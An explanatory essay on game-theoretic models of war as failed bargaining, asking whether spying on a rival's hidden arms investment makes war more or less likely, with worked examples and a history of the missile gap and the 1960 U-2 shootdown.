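# Does Spying on a Rival's Hidden Military Investment Make War Less Likely or More Likely?

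## Why hidden arms can cause war, and what a spy can change

Military espionage is the secret collection of information about another state's weapons, forces and plans. *A Spy in the Fold*, Dictus's doctoral dissertation on intelligence and conflict, puts American spending on the intelligence community at almost $900 billion between 2007 and 2018. Part of the demand for intelligence comes from hidden investment, meaning spending on military capability that a rival cannot directly observe. The rival must decide what to offer, what to build and whether to attack without knowing what it faces. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether spying on such investment makes war less likely or more likely.

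Formal theories mostly treat war as a failure of bargaining. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is their standard starting point. It examines why states fight when both would do better by agreeing on the result beforehand and avoiding the costs of war. Fearon's theory treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out leaders who profit from a war while others bear its costs.

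### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side bears a cost whether it wins or loses. A state's war payoff is what it expects to get from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the territory's value, minus its cost of war. If A wins with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and each side's cost of war is 0.1, then A's war payoff is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

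Together the two states expect 0.8 from fighting over something worth 1, because the war would destroy the other 0.2. Both therefore do better than war under any division that gives A more than 0.6 and B more than 0.2, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which in Fearon's notation runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each state's cost of war. The width of the range is always the sum of these costs. A weak state gets a small share, but it still does better by accepting that share than by fighting for more.

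The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory and that both sides know this, even if their estimates differ. It also assumes that leaders do not prefer gambling for the whole stake to taking a sure share of it, and that the states can divide the stake. Fearon thinks that dividing it is rarely a problem, since states can pay each other money or trade one issue against another. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) goes further. It argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal because the two sides could draw lots for it, but that nothing obliges the loser to respect the draw.

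### Private information

Now suppose B's strength is secret. Meirowitz and Sartori argued in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (2008) that self-interested states may keep their strength secret on purpose. If B is weak, the figures above hold. If B has armed, it wins with probability 0.6, its war payoff rises to 0.5, and the range for A's share drops to 0.3 to 0.5. The two ranges do not overlap, so no single division suits both cases.

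A must make an offer anyway. A weak B would accept 0.2, but a strong B would reject it and fight. Either type would accept 0.5, but that gives a weak B 0.3 more than necessary. If A puts the chance of a strong B at one in four, the small offer has a 75 percent chance of leaving A with 0.8 and a 25 percent chance of leading to a war worth 0.3 to A, for an average of 0.675. The large offer leaves A with 0.5. A therefore makes the small offer and runs a 25 percent risk of war. Powell calls this the risk-return trade-off.

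B could tell A the truth, but a weak B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2 by claiming to be strong, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proved a general version of this for statements that B loses nothing by making. Unless A chooses its demand at random, it will make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain. A state can make its warnings believable by doing something a weaker state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but such steps also risk war.

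States also hide strength that they do have. On the eve of the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were nearly sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The two estimated chances of victory added up to more than 1. When such optimism goes far enough, the bargaining range vanishes. If two states each feel sure of winning, and war would cost each of them 0.2 of the value of what they are disputing, each will insist on at least 0.8 of it. Japan's leaders had the better estimate partly because their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and partly because they knew how much their own untested army had improved. They could not share this knowledge with Russia, which would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Japan's spying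 did not prevent the war because Russia, not Japan, had misjudged its rival.

Secrecy about arms is harder to negotiate around than other kinds of secrecy. *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), compares it with a case in which rivals know each other's strength and are unsure only how much the other minds the cost of fighting. A mediator can then propose a division in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept it whatever their private costs. When strength itself is secret, sometimes no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, as in the example above. A settlement that always kept the peace would have to give a strong B at least 0.5, and a weak B as much, since a weak B could pose as a strong one. A would get at most 0.5, but its average payoff from war, with a one-in-four chance of a strong B, is 0.525, so it would rather fight.

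### The commitment problem

War can also break out between states that know everything about each other. One cause is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit greater strength later. Suppose A and B divide a stake of 1 every year, and each values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war costs each side 1 and settles the division permanently. A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year, and both sides know it will be 0.8 from next year on.

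If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole stake this year, worth 1. From next year A will leave B only 0.1 a year, just enough to keep B from fighting, and those later shares are worth 0.9 to B today. Peace is therefore worth 1.9 to B, less than the 5 it expects from war, so B attacks. Both states would do better under a treaty that gave A 0.4 every year. B would get 6 instead of 5, and A would get 4 instead of 3. A would sign such a treaty today but would have a strong incentive to break it next year.

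Fearon's general condition for an attack of this kind is δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the power shift, δ is the weight on next year and c<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01. B fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" once A has grown. It holds no false belief and does not expect A to attack it later.

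Better information cannot solve this problem, and it can cause the war. If A's new strength came from a secret programme that B did not suspect, B would stay at peace this year. A report exposing the programme would give B a reason to strike, and a state may strike on suspicion alone, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003. Powell makes a related point about Britain in the 1930s, which was at first deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy him. War became more likely as the uncertainty lifted, because Britain was learning that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that if Hitler truly wanted land in the East, he saw no way of "accommodating him".

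### What a spy can do

Espionage can affect these two problems in several ways. One is observation, which tells a state what its rival has or is building. It changes the state's beliefs but not its chances of victory. Its value depends on its precision, the probability that a report is correct. A precision of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Observation can get around the obstacle to honest talk because a photograph of a missile site does not depend on the owner's word. In the example with a secretly armed B, a perfect report would let A offer 0.2 to a weak rival and 0.5 to a strong one, and neither would fight.

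Theft is spying that takes designs, code or other know-how, which adds to the spying state's own capability and so changes each side's chance of winning. If a weak B stole the plans of a weapon and its chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the bargaining range for A's share would fall from 0.6–0.8 to 0.3–0.5, whether or not B had learned anything about A's arsenal. If A saw the theft coming and could not stop it, A would face the commitment problem, now as the declining state. A single agent who copies a blueprint may both reveal what the rival is building and help his own side build it.

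Spies can also help a state choose the targets and timing of an attack. In 1904, intelligence helped Japan's planners develop an effective offensive. Fearon's algebra shows why such knowledge is dangerous even when neither side misjudges the other. Suppose that A's chance of winning is higher if it strikes first than if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share exceeds its chance of winning after striking first, minus its cost of war. B will keep the peace only if A's share is less than A's chance of winning after B strikes first, plus B's cost. If each side's cost is 0.1, no share meets both conditions once the gap between A's two chances of winning exceeds 0.2. The better a spy is at locating the enemy's forces, the larger that gap is likely to be.

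Finally, a spy who is discovered can provoke the rival. According to an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, an online magazine of history and politics, the target of an espionage operation often cannot tell whether the intruder wants information or is preparing an attack, because the methods overlap. In computer networks, for example, the tools for copying data are also the tools for sabotage. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the flight itself caused a crisis.

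### The hopeful view and the worried view

The hopeful view is that spies make war less likely by supplying facts that rivals will not share. Dictus holds that investing in intelligence reduces uncertainty. Mark Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015) quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd on the underlying principle: "If uncertainty leads to cooperation failure, then information can lead to conflict resolution." A formal model in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) has a similar result. Two players each prepare a move and scout the other's preparations. They clash most often when their scouting is no more accurate than a coin toss, and never when it is perfect.

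Some fear that spying encourages hiding, arming and attack. One reason is that the target reacts. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) reports a result by Solan and Yariv (2004), who studied games in which one player can buy information about the other's move. The purchase has a direct effect through what the buyer learns and an opposing, indirect effect because the other player knows about the spying. Another reason is that one side may know more than the other. The Engelsberg essay argues that a state with a temporary advantage in intelligence will be tempted to use it, and cites Israel's attack on the Arab armies in 1967 as an example. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, found something similar in a contest of nerves. Better information on both sides made peace more likely, but a small gain on one side could make it less likely if the two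 started out unequal. The parallel is loose because their players learn about their own stakes, not a rival's arms.

Fey, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, gave the most direct proof that spying can make war more likely. In Fey's model, one state makes an offer without knowing its chance of winning a war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before making the offer, it receives one report, from espionage or another source, that is either good or bad news. Good news is more likely when its real chance of winning is higher. If war costs each side 0.1, the risk of war without a report is 0.80. After bad news the state asks for less, but the risk rises to 0.84 because its rival is now much more likely to be strong. Earlier work by Arena and Wolford (2012), which Fey discusses, had found that a state may rationally choose a level of spying that exposes it to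 reports that raise the risk of war.

The comparison needs care, because bad news tends to come when the rival really is strong. A state in that position that went without the report would have kept its higher demand and faced a risk of 0.96. Working through Fey's formulas for both kinds of news gives these figures:

| | Risk of war if the state gets no report | Risk of war if it gets the report |
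|---|---|---|
| Cases that produce bad news | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Cases that produce good news | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.76 |

With these numbers, a reassuring report raises the risk of war because it leads the state to demand more, but a single report still lowers the risk on average. Fey also shows that for some costs and beliefs, the risk will almost certainly be higher after many reports than it was at the start, and it falls to zero only in the very long run. His main game holds both sides' strength fixed, so neither side hides weapons from the spy or builds more in response to spying.

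## A bargaining game solved with and without a spy

In Fearon's and Fey's models, one state is strong or weak from the start, and its rival does not know which. Meirowitz and Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, explain how such secrets arise. In their models, two states begin with no secrets from each other, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. If the talks fail, they fight, and what each can expect from war depends on both investments. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how much it has built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and why they so often disagree about which of them is stronger.

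Bargaining gives a state an incentive to do the opposite of what its rival expects. If the rival is sure the state has armed, it will make a good offer, which the state could have had without paying for the arms. If the rival is sure the state has not armed, it will make a poor offer, and the state would have done better to arm. The rival therefore cannot remain sure either way.

Hidden investment causes similar guessing in commerce. Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016), in *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, cite work by Gul (2001) on bargains in which one party can secretly invest in the item for sale. When the bargaining is inefficient, that party invests too little and leaves the other unsure how much it has invested. Arms are different because they add nothing to the thing in dispute and only improve their owner's position if the talks fail. Aköz, Anbarcı and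 Rong (2018), in *Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions*, found that a party making this kind of investment spends too much.

### The game without a spy

This illustrative game does not come from a published paper. It reuses the figures from the earlier example of a secretly armed B, but now B chooses whether to arm. States A and B dispute a stake worth 1. B first decides in secret whether to arm, which costs it 0.2. A then makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. War costs each side 0.1, which is already subtracted from the war payoffs that follow. B gets 0.2 from war if it is unarmed and 0.5 if it is armed, before subtracting the cost of the arms. A gets 0.6 from war against an unarmed B and 0.3 against an armed one.

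A's only two sensible offers are again 0.5, which any B will accept, and 0.2, which only an unarmed B will accept. An offer of 0.3 or 0.4 would give an unarmed B more than necessary, and an armed B would still reject it. The table shows the result of each combination. B's figures include the cost of arming.

| | A offers 0.5 | A offers 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| B arms | Peace: A gets 0.5, B gets 0.3 | War: A gets 0.3, B gets 0.3 |
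| B does not arm | Peace: A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | Peace: A gets 0.8, B gets 0.2 |

No predictable choice by B is stable. If B were certain to arm, A would offer 0.5 to avoid a war, and B would do better by not arming, because it would get the same 0.5 and save the 0.2. If B were certain not to arm, A would offer 0.2, and B would do better by arming, because it would get 0.3 instead.

The game therefore settles into mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with set probabilities so that its rival cannot predict the choice. Each side's probabilities must make the other's two choices equally good. An armed B gets 0.3 whatever A offers. An unarmed B gets 0.2 from the small offer and 0.5 from the large one, so B does equally well either way if A makes the large offer one time in three. A gets 0.5 from the large offer. From the small offer it gets 0.8 if B is unarmed and 0.3 if B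 is armed, which averages 0.5 when B arms with probability 0.6.

War breaks out when B has armed and A makes the small offer, which happens with probability 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.4. A's average payoff is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so 0.2 of the stake is lost, 0.12 to arms and 0.08 to war. The result holds even if neither government chooses at random, because the probabilities can equally describe how unsure each side is about the other's decision.

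### A spy that B knows about

Suppose A has a spy who sends one report, "armed" or "unarmed", after B makes its choice and before A makes its offer. Both sides know the spy's precision, but B does not see the report.

B now has to consider what the spy might report about each choice, and A has to consider how often B arms before it can judge how much weight to give a report. A will make the large offer only if it thinks the chance that B is armed is at least 0.6. That threshold comes from the payoffs, so the spy does not change it.

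Suppose the spy's precision is 0.6 and B arms half the time. In 100 plays, the spy reports "armed" for 30 of the 50 armed Bs and, mistakenly, for 20 of the 50 unarmed ones. An "armed" report is therefore correct 30 times in 50, or 0.6, which is exactly the probability at which A is willing to make either offer. Only 20 of the 50 "unarmed" reports are wrong, so A makes the small offer when it gets one. If A responds to an "armed" report with the large offer five times in six, an unarmed B still gets the large offer one time in three, and B has no reason to change its choice. War follows when A makes the small offer to an armed B, which happens in all 20 cases where the spy missed the arms and in 5 of the 30 where he found them. The risk of war is 0.25, down from 0.4 without a spy.

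The table gives the solution for other precisions.

| Precision of the spy | Probability that B arms | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (worthless) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Better spying reduces both arming and war until its precision reaches 0.65. Both rise sharply between 0.65 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the risk of war falls again, but B arms increasingly often.

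The break comes at a precision of two-thirds because B is willing to stay unarmed only if an unarmed B gets the large offer at least one time in three. If the spy is wrong more than a third of the time, his mistaken "armed" reports can provide this chance without A ever having to make the large offer after an "unarmed" report. B must also arm rarely enough that an "armed" report leaves A unsure whether B is armed, so B must arm less often as the spy gets better.

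If the spy is wrong less than a third of the time, false alarms alone don't bring an unarmed B the large offer often enough to make staying unarmed worthwhile. Staying unarmed is worthwhile only if A also sometimes makes that offer after an "unarmed" report. A will do so only if it thinks a B reported as unarmed still has a 0.6 chance of being armed, which requires B to arm most of the time.

At a precision of 0.7, B arms in 70 of every 90 plays. The spy misses the arming in 21 of those 70 plays and correctly reports B as unarmed in 14 of the other 20. So 21 of the 35 "unarmed" reports are wrong, which is again a share of exactly 0.6. A makes the small offer after 20 of every 21 "unarmed" reports. This leads to 20 wars in 90 plays, a risk of 0.22.

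When the spy's precision, q, is below two-thirds, B arms with probability 3(1 − q)/(3 − q) and the risk of war is (3 − 4q)/(3 − q). Above two-thirds, B arms with probability 3q/(2 + q) and the risk is 2(1 − q)/(2 + q). As q crosses two-thirds, the probability of arming jumps from 0.43 to 0.75 and the risk of war from 0.14 to 0.25. The risk doesn't return to 0.14 until q reaches 0.8.

The position of the jump depends on the cost of arming. If arming cost 0.1 instead of 0.2, an unarmed B would need the large offer two times in three, and a spy that is right more than half the time doesn't make that many mistakes. The early fall in arming and the jump would both disappear. A better spy would mean more arming and less war from the start, with the risk of war falling steadily from 0.2 to zero. The jump is sharp partly because B has only two levels of arms and the spy has only two possible reports.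 A game with many levels might produce a smoother change.

### Peace with certain arming

As in the earlier example, a perfect spy lets A offer B exactly enough to avoid a war, so they never fight. But an unarmed B gets 0.2, while an armed B gets 0.5, or 0.3 after paying for the arms, so B always arms. Perfect observation therefore lowers the probability of war from 0.4 to 0 and raises the probability of arming from 0.6 to 1.

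If B stayed unarmed and received 0.3, it would be no worse off than if it armed, and A would keep 0.7 instead of 0.5. But A cannot commit to giving B 0.3. B arms because it expects that once A's spy has confirmed that B is unarmed, A will have no reason to give B more than 0.2.

In the game studied by Aköz and colleagues, one party can make an offer at any time, before or after the other party has improved its fallback position, which is what it would get if the talks failed. When both know everything, the best offer comes before the investment and compensates the other party for what it would have gained by investing, after costs, so no one invests. In the example here, this would be an offer of 0.3 before B arms. Aköz and colleagues suggest that a great power might make such a deal with a small, closed country such as Iran or North Korea, whose initial weapons outsiders cannot observe exactly.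 The solution works if an accepted offer is binding, as it is in their game, but a real state could take the payment and arm later, and the great power could later reduce the payment.

Other ways of preventing war can have the same side effect. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, argue that institutions that make war less likely can encourage states to enter disputes and to arm for them. The risk of war helps deter states from starting disputes, so reducing that risk weakens the deterrent. A perfect spy too makes arming safe, since an armed B can be sure of getting the offer it wants.

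### A spy that B does not know about

In this game, A gains nothing from a precise spy that B knows about, because B arms more often and this cancels the value of the information. When the spy is perfect, B always arms, and A always gives up half the stake and keeps 0.5, which is what it averaged without a spy. A also averages 0.5 at every other precision above two-thirds. After an "armed" report, A makes the large offer and keeps 0.5. After an "unarmed" report, B is still so likely to be armed that the small offer is worth no more than 0.5 to A on average.

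A secret spy is worth more to A than a known one. If B believes that it is unobserved, it arms with probability 0.6, as before. A perfect spy then lets A make the right offer every time, so they never fight. A gets 0.5 from an armed B and 0.8 from an unarmed one, an average of 0.62. B's average payoff drops from 0.3 to 0.26, because an unarmed B no longer gets the occasional large offer. The table compares A's payoffs from a known and a secret spy.

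| Precision of the spy | A's payoff if B knows about the spy | A's payoff if B does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A is better off if B knows about a mediocre spy. A known spy with a precision of 0.65 makes B arm less often, and A gains more from this than from the spy's reports. With a precision above two-thirds, A would rather keep the spy secret. Solan and Yariv's two opposing effects both appear in the table, except that B's reaction helps A when the spy is mediocre.

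A can gain from a spy even if B suspects that A has one. Suppose B thinks there is some chance that A has a perfect spy, and that otherwise A has none. As long as that chance is below two-thirds, B still arms with probability 0.6, and A still gets 0.62 if it has the spy. If A has no spy, it offsets B's suspicion by making the large offer more often, which also reduces the risk of war. When the chance is above two-thirds, B always arms and the spy is worthless.

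The gain disappears if B can work out that A would want to buy a spy. Suppose a perfect spy costs 0.03, and B knows the price but cannot see whether A has paid it. If B armed with probability 0.6, A would always buy, since the information would be worth 0.12. B would then always arm, and A would have no reason to buy. In equilibrium, B arms with probability 0.9 and A buys the spy with probability two-thirds. When A has no spy, it offers 0.5 and there is no war. When A buys the spy, its average payoff after paying for it is also 0.5. A profits from secret spying only if B underestimates how likely it is.

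As long as B knows how precise the spy is, its payoff is 0.3 at every level of precision, so in this game it has no reason to pay for concealment. Real states often do pay for it, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests, so they must have motives that the game leaves out.

### If B makes the offer

Some of these results depend on A making the only offer, which lets A keep everything above the least B will accept. Suppose instead that B chooses whether to arm and then makes one demand, and A must either accept it or fight. If A knew B was unarmed, B could keep 0.4 and leave A its war payoff of 0.6. If A knew B was armed, B could keep 0.7, or 0.5 after the cost of arming.

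Without a spy, an unarmed B could also demand 0.7. It would get 0.7 if A accepted and 0.2 if A fought, while an armed B making the same demand would get 0.5 or 0.3. Arming is therefore better than bluffing only if A accepts the demand no more than one time in three. But then an armed B gets at most 0.37 on average, less than the 0.4 an unarmed B can get by asking for it. An armed B would get even less from a smaller demand. B therefore never arms and demands 0.4, and A accepts without having to guess whether B is armed, so there is no war.

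Now suppose A has a perfect spy and B knows it. B can prove that it is armed without announcing it, so it always arms and keeps 0.7. A gets 0.3, half of what it had without the spy. Peace holds in both cases, but the spying causes B to arm.

So the risk of war without a spy, the fall in that risk as spying improves and the jump at two-thirds all depend on A making the offer. A's gain from a secret spy does too, because a spy has nothing to find if B never arms. If observation is perfect, B will arm under either rule. Arming moves the whole bargaining range by 0.3 in B's favour, so B gains 0.3 for a cost of 0.2 under any rule that always gives it the same position within the range.

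### Noisy reports and the risk of war

Few published models include all the parts of this game. The closest in design is Arena and Wolford's 2012 model, which Fey summarises. In it, a state that does not know its opponent's strength chooses how much to spend on arms and how much on intelligence. It then receives a noisy report about the opponent, and the report's accuracy depends on the intelligence budget. Their finding that a rational state may choose spying that can raise the risk of war comes from this model. In their model the spying state decides how much to arm, whereas in the game above the observed state does.

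Fey's own model leaves out these choices to show that learning alone can raise the risk of war. Giving the rival a chance to settle before the report arrives doesn't change the risk after the report. Fey added an early offer to the game, and no type of rival accepts it. Only the weakest would be tempted to settle before the report exposed them, so the state making the offer would demand more until the offer was no longer attractive.

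Reed (2003) showed in a similar bargaining model that less uncertainty always means less war, which seems to contradict Fey. But Reed reduced the spread of a state's beliefs about its rival while holding the average fixed. A spy's report normally changes the average too, as it does in Fey's model.

Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, makes the same objection in a chapter written with Thomas Jensen. They argue that Reed's method is suited to comparing crises with different levels of uncertainty, but less suited to showing what happens in a given crisis when intelligence improves. That requires averaging over every report the spy might send, including the wrong ones.

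In Balsgaard's model, state A makes the only offer and does not know B's cost of war, which is low, medium or high with equal probability. A receives a report naming one of the three. The report's precision, the probability that it is correct, ranges from one-third, which is no better than a guess, to 1. B's cost is fixed, so B cannot respond to the spying.

Suppose that the two sides are equally strong, that war costs A 0.3, and that it costs B 0.1, 0.15 or 0.4. According to Balsgaard's formulas, there is no war while the precision of A's reports is below 0.57. A does not trust the reports enough to act on them, so it demands only 0.6 of the stake, which any B would accept. Above 0.57, A believes a report that B's cost is high and demands 0.9. If the report is wrong, B fights. The risk of war jumps from zero to 0.14, then slowly falls to 0.07 as precision increases. At a precision of 0.78,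 A also starts to act on reports that B's cost is medium, and the risk rises to 0.11. It returns to zero only when the reports are perfect.

A makes no errors of reasoning in this model. As its reports improve, A is wrong less often, but it is more confident when it is wrong and so takes greater risks. The increase can occur even when the risk starts at the highest level the model allows. The jump in the game above has a different cause, which is B's decision to arm more as A's reports improve. In this model, better spying can make war more likely even if the target does not respond to it.

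### States that learn about themselves

A state may not know its own strength either. It can find out through secret exercises, weapons tests or a proxy war, and its rival then has to guess whether it has learned anything and, if so, what. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) gives the example of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercise, which was partly meant to establish how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

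In the model, one state makes an offer and the other, the receiver, accepts it or fights. The receiver can first pay to learn its own strength, and the proposer does not see whether it has done so. If the proposer thinks the receiver has learned nothing, it offers exactly the receiver's average payoff from war. This offer makes learning most valuable because the receiver is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost anything it learns could change its choice. Offering so little therefore gives the receiver a reason to acquire private information.

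The outcome depends on the cost of learning. If it is high, the receiver stays ignorant and accepts the offer. If it is low, the receiver always learns, and fights when it turns out to be stronger than the offer reflects. At intermediate costs, the receiver learns with some probability, and the risk of war is highest.

Suppose the receiver's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and war costs each side three-sixteenths of the stake. Their formulas then give a risk of war of 0.25 if learning costs less than about 0.016 of the stake. As the cost rises to about 0.063, the risk rises to 0.40. Above that cost, the risk drops to zero. In the middle range, a higher cost makes the receiver learn less often, but it also makes the proposer's offers less generous, and a receiver that has learned it is strong is more likely to reject them. The second effect is larger,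 so the risk rises.

If the uncertainty about strength is large compared with the costs of war, moderate learning costs are dangerous for another reason. The proposer sometimes makes a low offer that a receiver will accept if it has found out that it is weak. A receiver that has learned nothing will reject the same offer and fight, so more learning would mean less war in that situation. This kind of war can happen only because the proposer is unsure whether its rival has learned.

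Gibilisco and colleagues describe their work as a complement to models in which the hidden choice is investment in arms. They cite Meirowitz and Sartori, along with Debs and Monteiro (2014). Debs and Monteiro showed that investment a rival cannot observe can create a commitment problem over time. The one-shot games above leave out this problem, since A never has the option of attacking before B's arms are ready, the choice the United States faced over Iraq.

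### Why states do not find out more

Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, argues that under broad conditions states will often not put more effort into uncovering their rivals' secrets or revealing their own, even if secrets cause wars. The ability to gather intelligence therefore does not break the link between uncertainty and war. One chapter, on "willful ignorance" in coercive bargaining, applies the argument to the Iraq War. The game solved here contains one simple reason not to spy. Above a precision of two-thirds, a spy that B knows about brings A no gain, so A would not pay even a small price for one, and the risk of war would stay at 0.4.

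A makes this choice alone and ignores what the spy would save both sides together. At a precision of 0.9, the war risk drops by 0.33, which would save 0.066 of the stake, but B would spend almost exactly as much on additional arms, so neither side ends up better off. If arms were socially useless but war cost each side far more than 0.1, an outsider would want A to buy the spy, but A might still not buy it.

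States may hide their military strength because it is worth more on the battlefield if the enemy does not know about it. The usual explanation is that a rival would not believe them if they revealed it, but Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and at little cost. In the game above, B's chance of winning does not depend on what A knows, which is one reason B has no motive to hide from a spy it knows about. If exposure let A prepare against B's weapons, each improvement in A's intelligence would reduce B's war payoff, and B would be willing to spend resources on concealment.

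### Testing the models

These models are hard to test because they predict effects in different directions. Fey notes that Ramsay (2008), using data on battles, found little support for the idea that battles end wars by revealing information. Kaplow and Gartzke (2014) measured military uncertainty directly and found preliminary support for the view that less uncertainty means less conflict. Fey thinks such mixed findings are to be expected. If information prevents some wars and causes others, a study of its average effect may find none.

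Gibilisco and colleagues also note that states choose whether to acquire secret information, and may do so most often when war is unlikely for other reasons. A simple comparison could then make secrecy look peaceful when it is not, or the reverse. They do cite one historical case that fits the usual view, Tchaouchev's (2025) study of how knowledge about gunpowder artillery spread in the fifteenth century. Rulers' uncertainty about what cannon could do fuelled conflict, which declined once battles had demonstrated their capabilities. But those demonstrations were public and brought both sides' beliefs into line, whereas a spy's report informs only one side.

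## The missile gap and the Cuban missile crisis, 1956 to 1962

In the games above, B gains by arming in secret. From 1957 the Soviet Union instead claimed to have large numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) when it had almost none. These missiles could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

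### The bluff

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik on 4 October. In November, a joint National Intelligence Estimate by the American intelligence agencies predicted that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traced this number to an earlier overestimate of Soviet bombers. In 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and forecasts soon reached 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast collapsed, but according to Kaplan the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied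 it to missiles.

Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate in Geneva said that ICBMs were in mass production. In November 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. But the missile programme had run into trouble, and the Soviet Union launched no ICBMs from its test range between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959, according to the CIA's history of the U-2 programme (1992). CIA analysts correctly took the pause as a sign of difficulties, while the Air Force thought it meant the missile was ready for use. In February 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s.

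### What the U-2 could and could not settle

The best source on the subject was the U-2, a CIA plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956. Soviet radar tracked it from the start, and Moscow protested with a list of dates, times and cities, according to the Cold War Museum. President Eisenhower approved each flight reluctantly. He allowed none in the 16 months before July 1959, partly to avoid provoking Moscow as a crisis over Berlin developed.

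The U-2 flights found no ICBM sites apart from the test range. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was so large that analysts expected to find it only near railways, which narrowed the search. But the U-2 was much better at confirming missiles than at ruling them out, because one photograph is enough to confirm a launch site, while ruling them out requires full coverage. The spy in the worked game, by contrast, is equally reliable whether B is armed or not. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries.

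Each service's estimate also matched its interests. The Air Force gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest.

Eisenhower had learned how the bomber forecast went wrong, and he doubted the new missile forecast. The U-2's spying reassured him but not his critics, because it was secret and Congress did not know about it. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, testified in January 1960, he could not tell the senators that his figures rested partly on overflights, and they questioned him sharply.

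### The shootdown and the Paris summit

Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev and the British and French leaders in Paris in May 1960. In February he told his advisers that his great asset at a summit was his reputation for honesty. According to his staff secretary's notes, he said that if the United States lost a U-2 during the talks, the Soviets could "put [it] on display in Moscow and ruin the President's effectiveness". He approved more flights anyway. In March, Air Force specialists warned the CIA that the newest Soviet anti-aircraft missile would probably hit a U-2 if its crew had enough warning. On 9 April Soviet radar picked up a U-2 early in its flight, but the defences reacted too slowly.

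On 1 May 1960, an anti-aircraft missile exploded near Francis Gary Powers's U-2 and brought it down, after what the National Security Archive counts as 23 successful overflights. Washington claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot alive. In Paris he demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed before serious talks began. The summit might not have achieved much anyway, because the two sides were far apart on Berlin, but the flight gave Khrushchev a reason to leave and damaged the reputation for honesty that Eisenhower had worried about losing.

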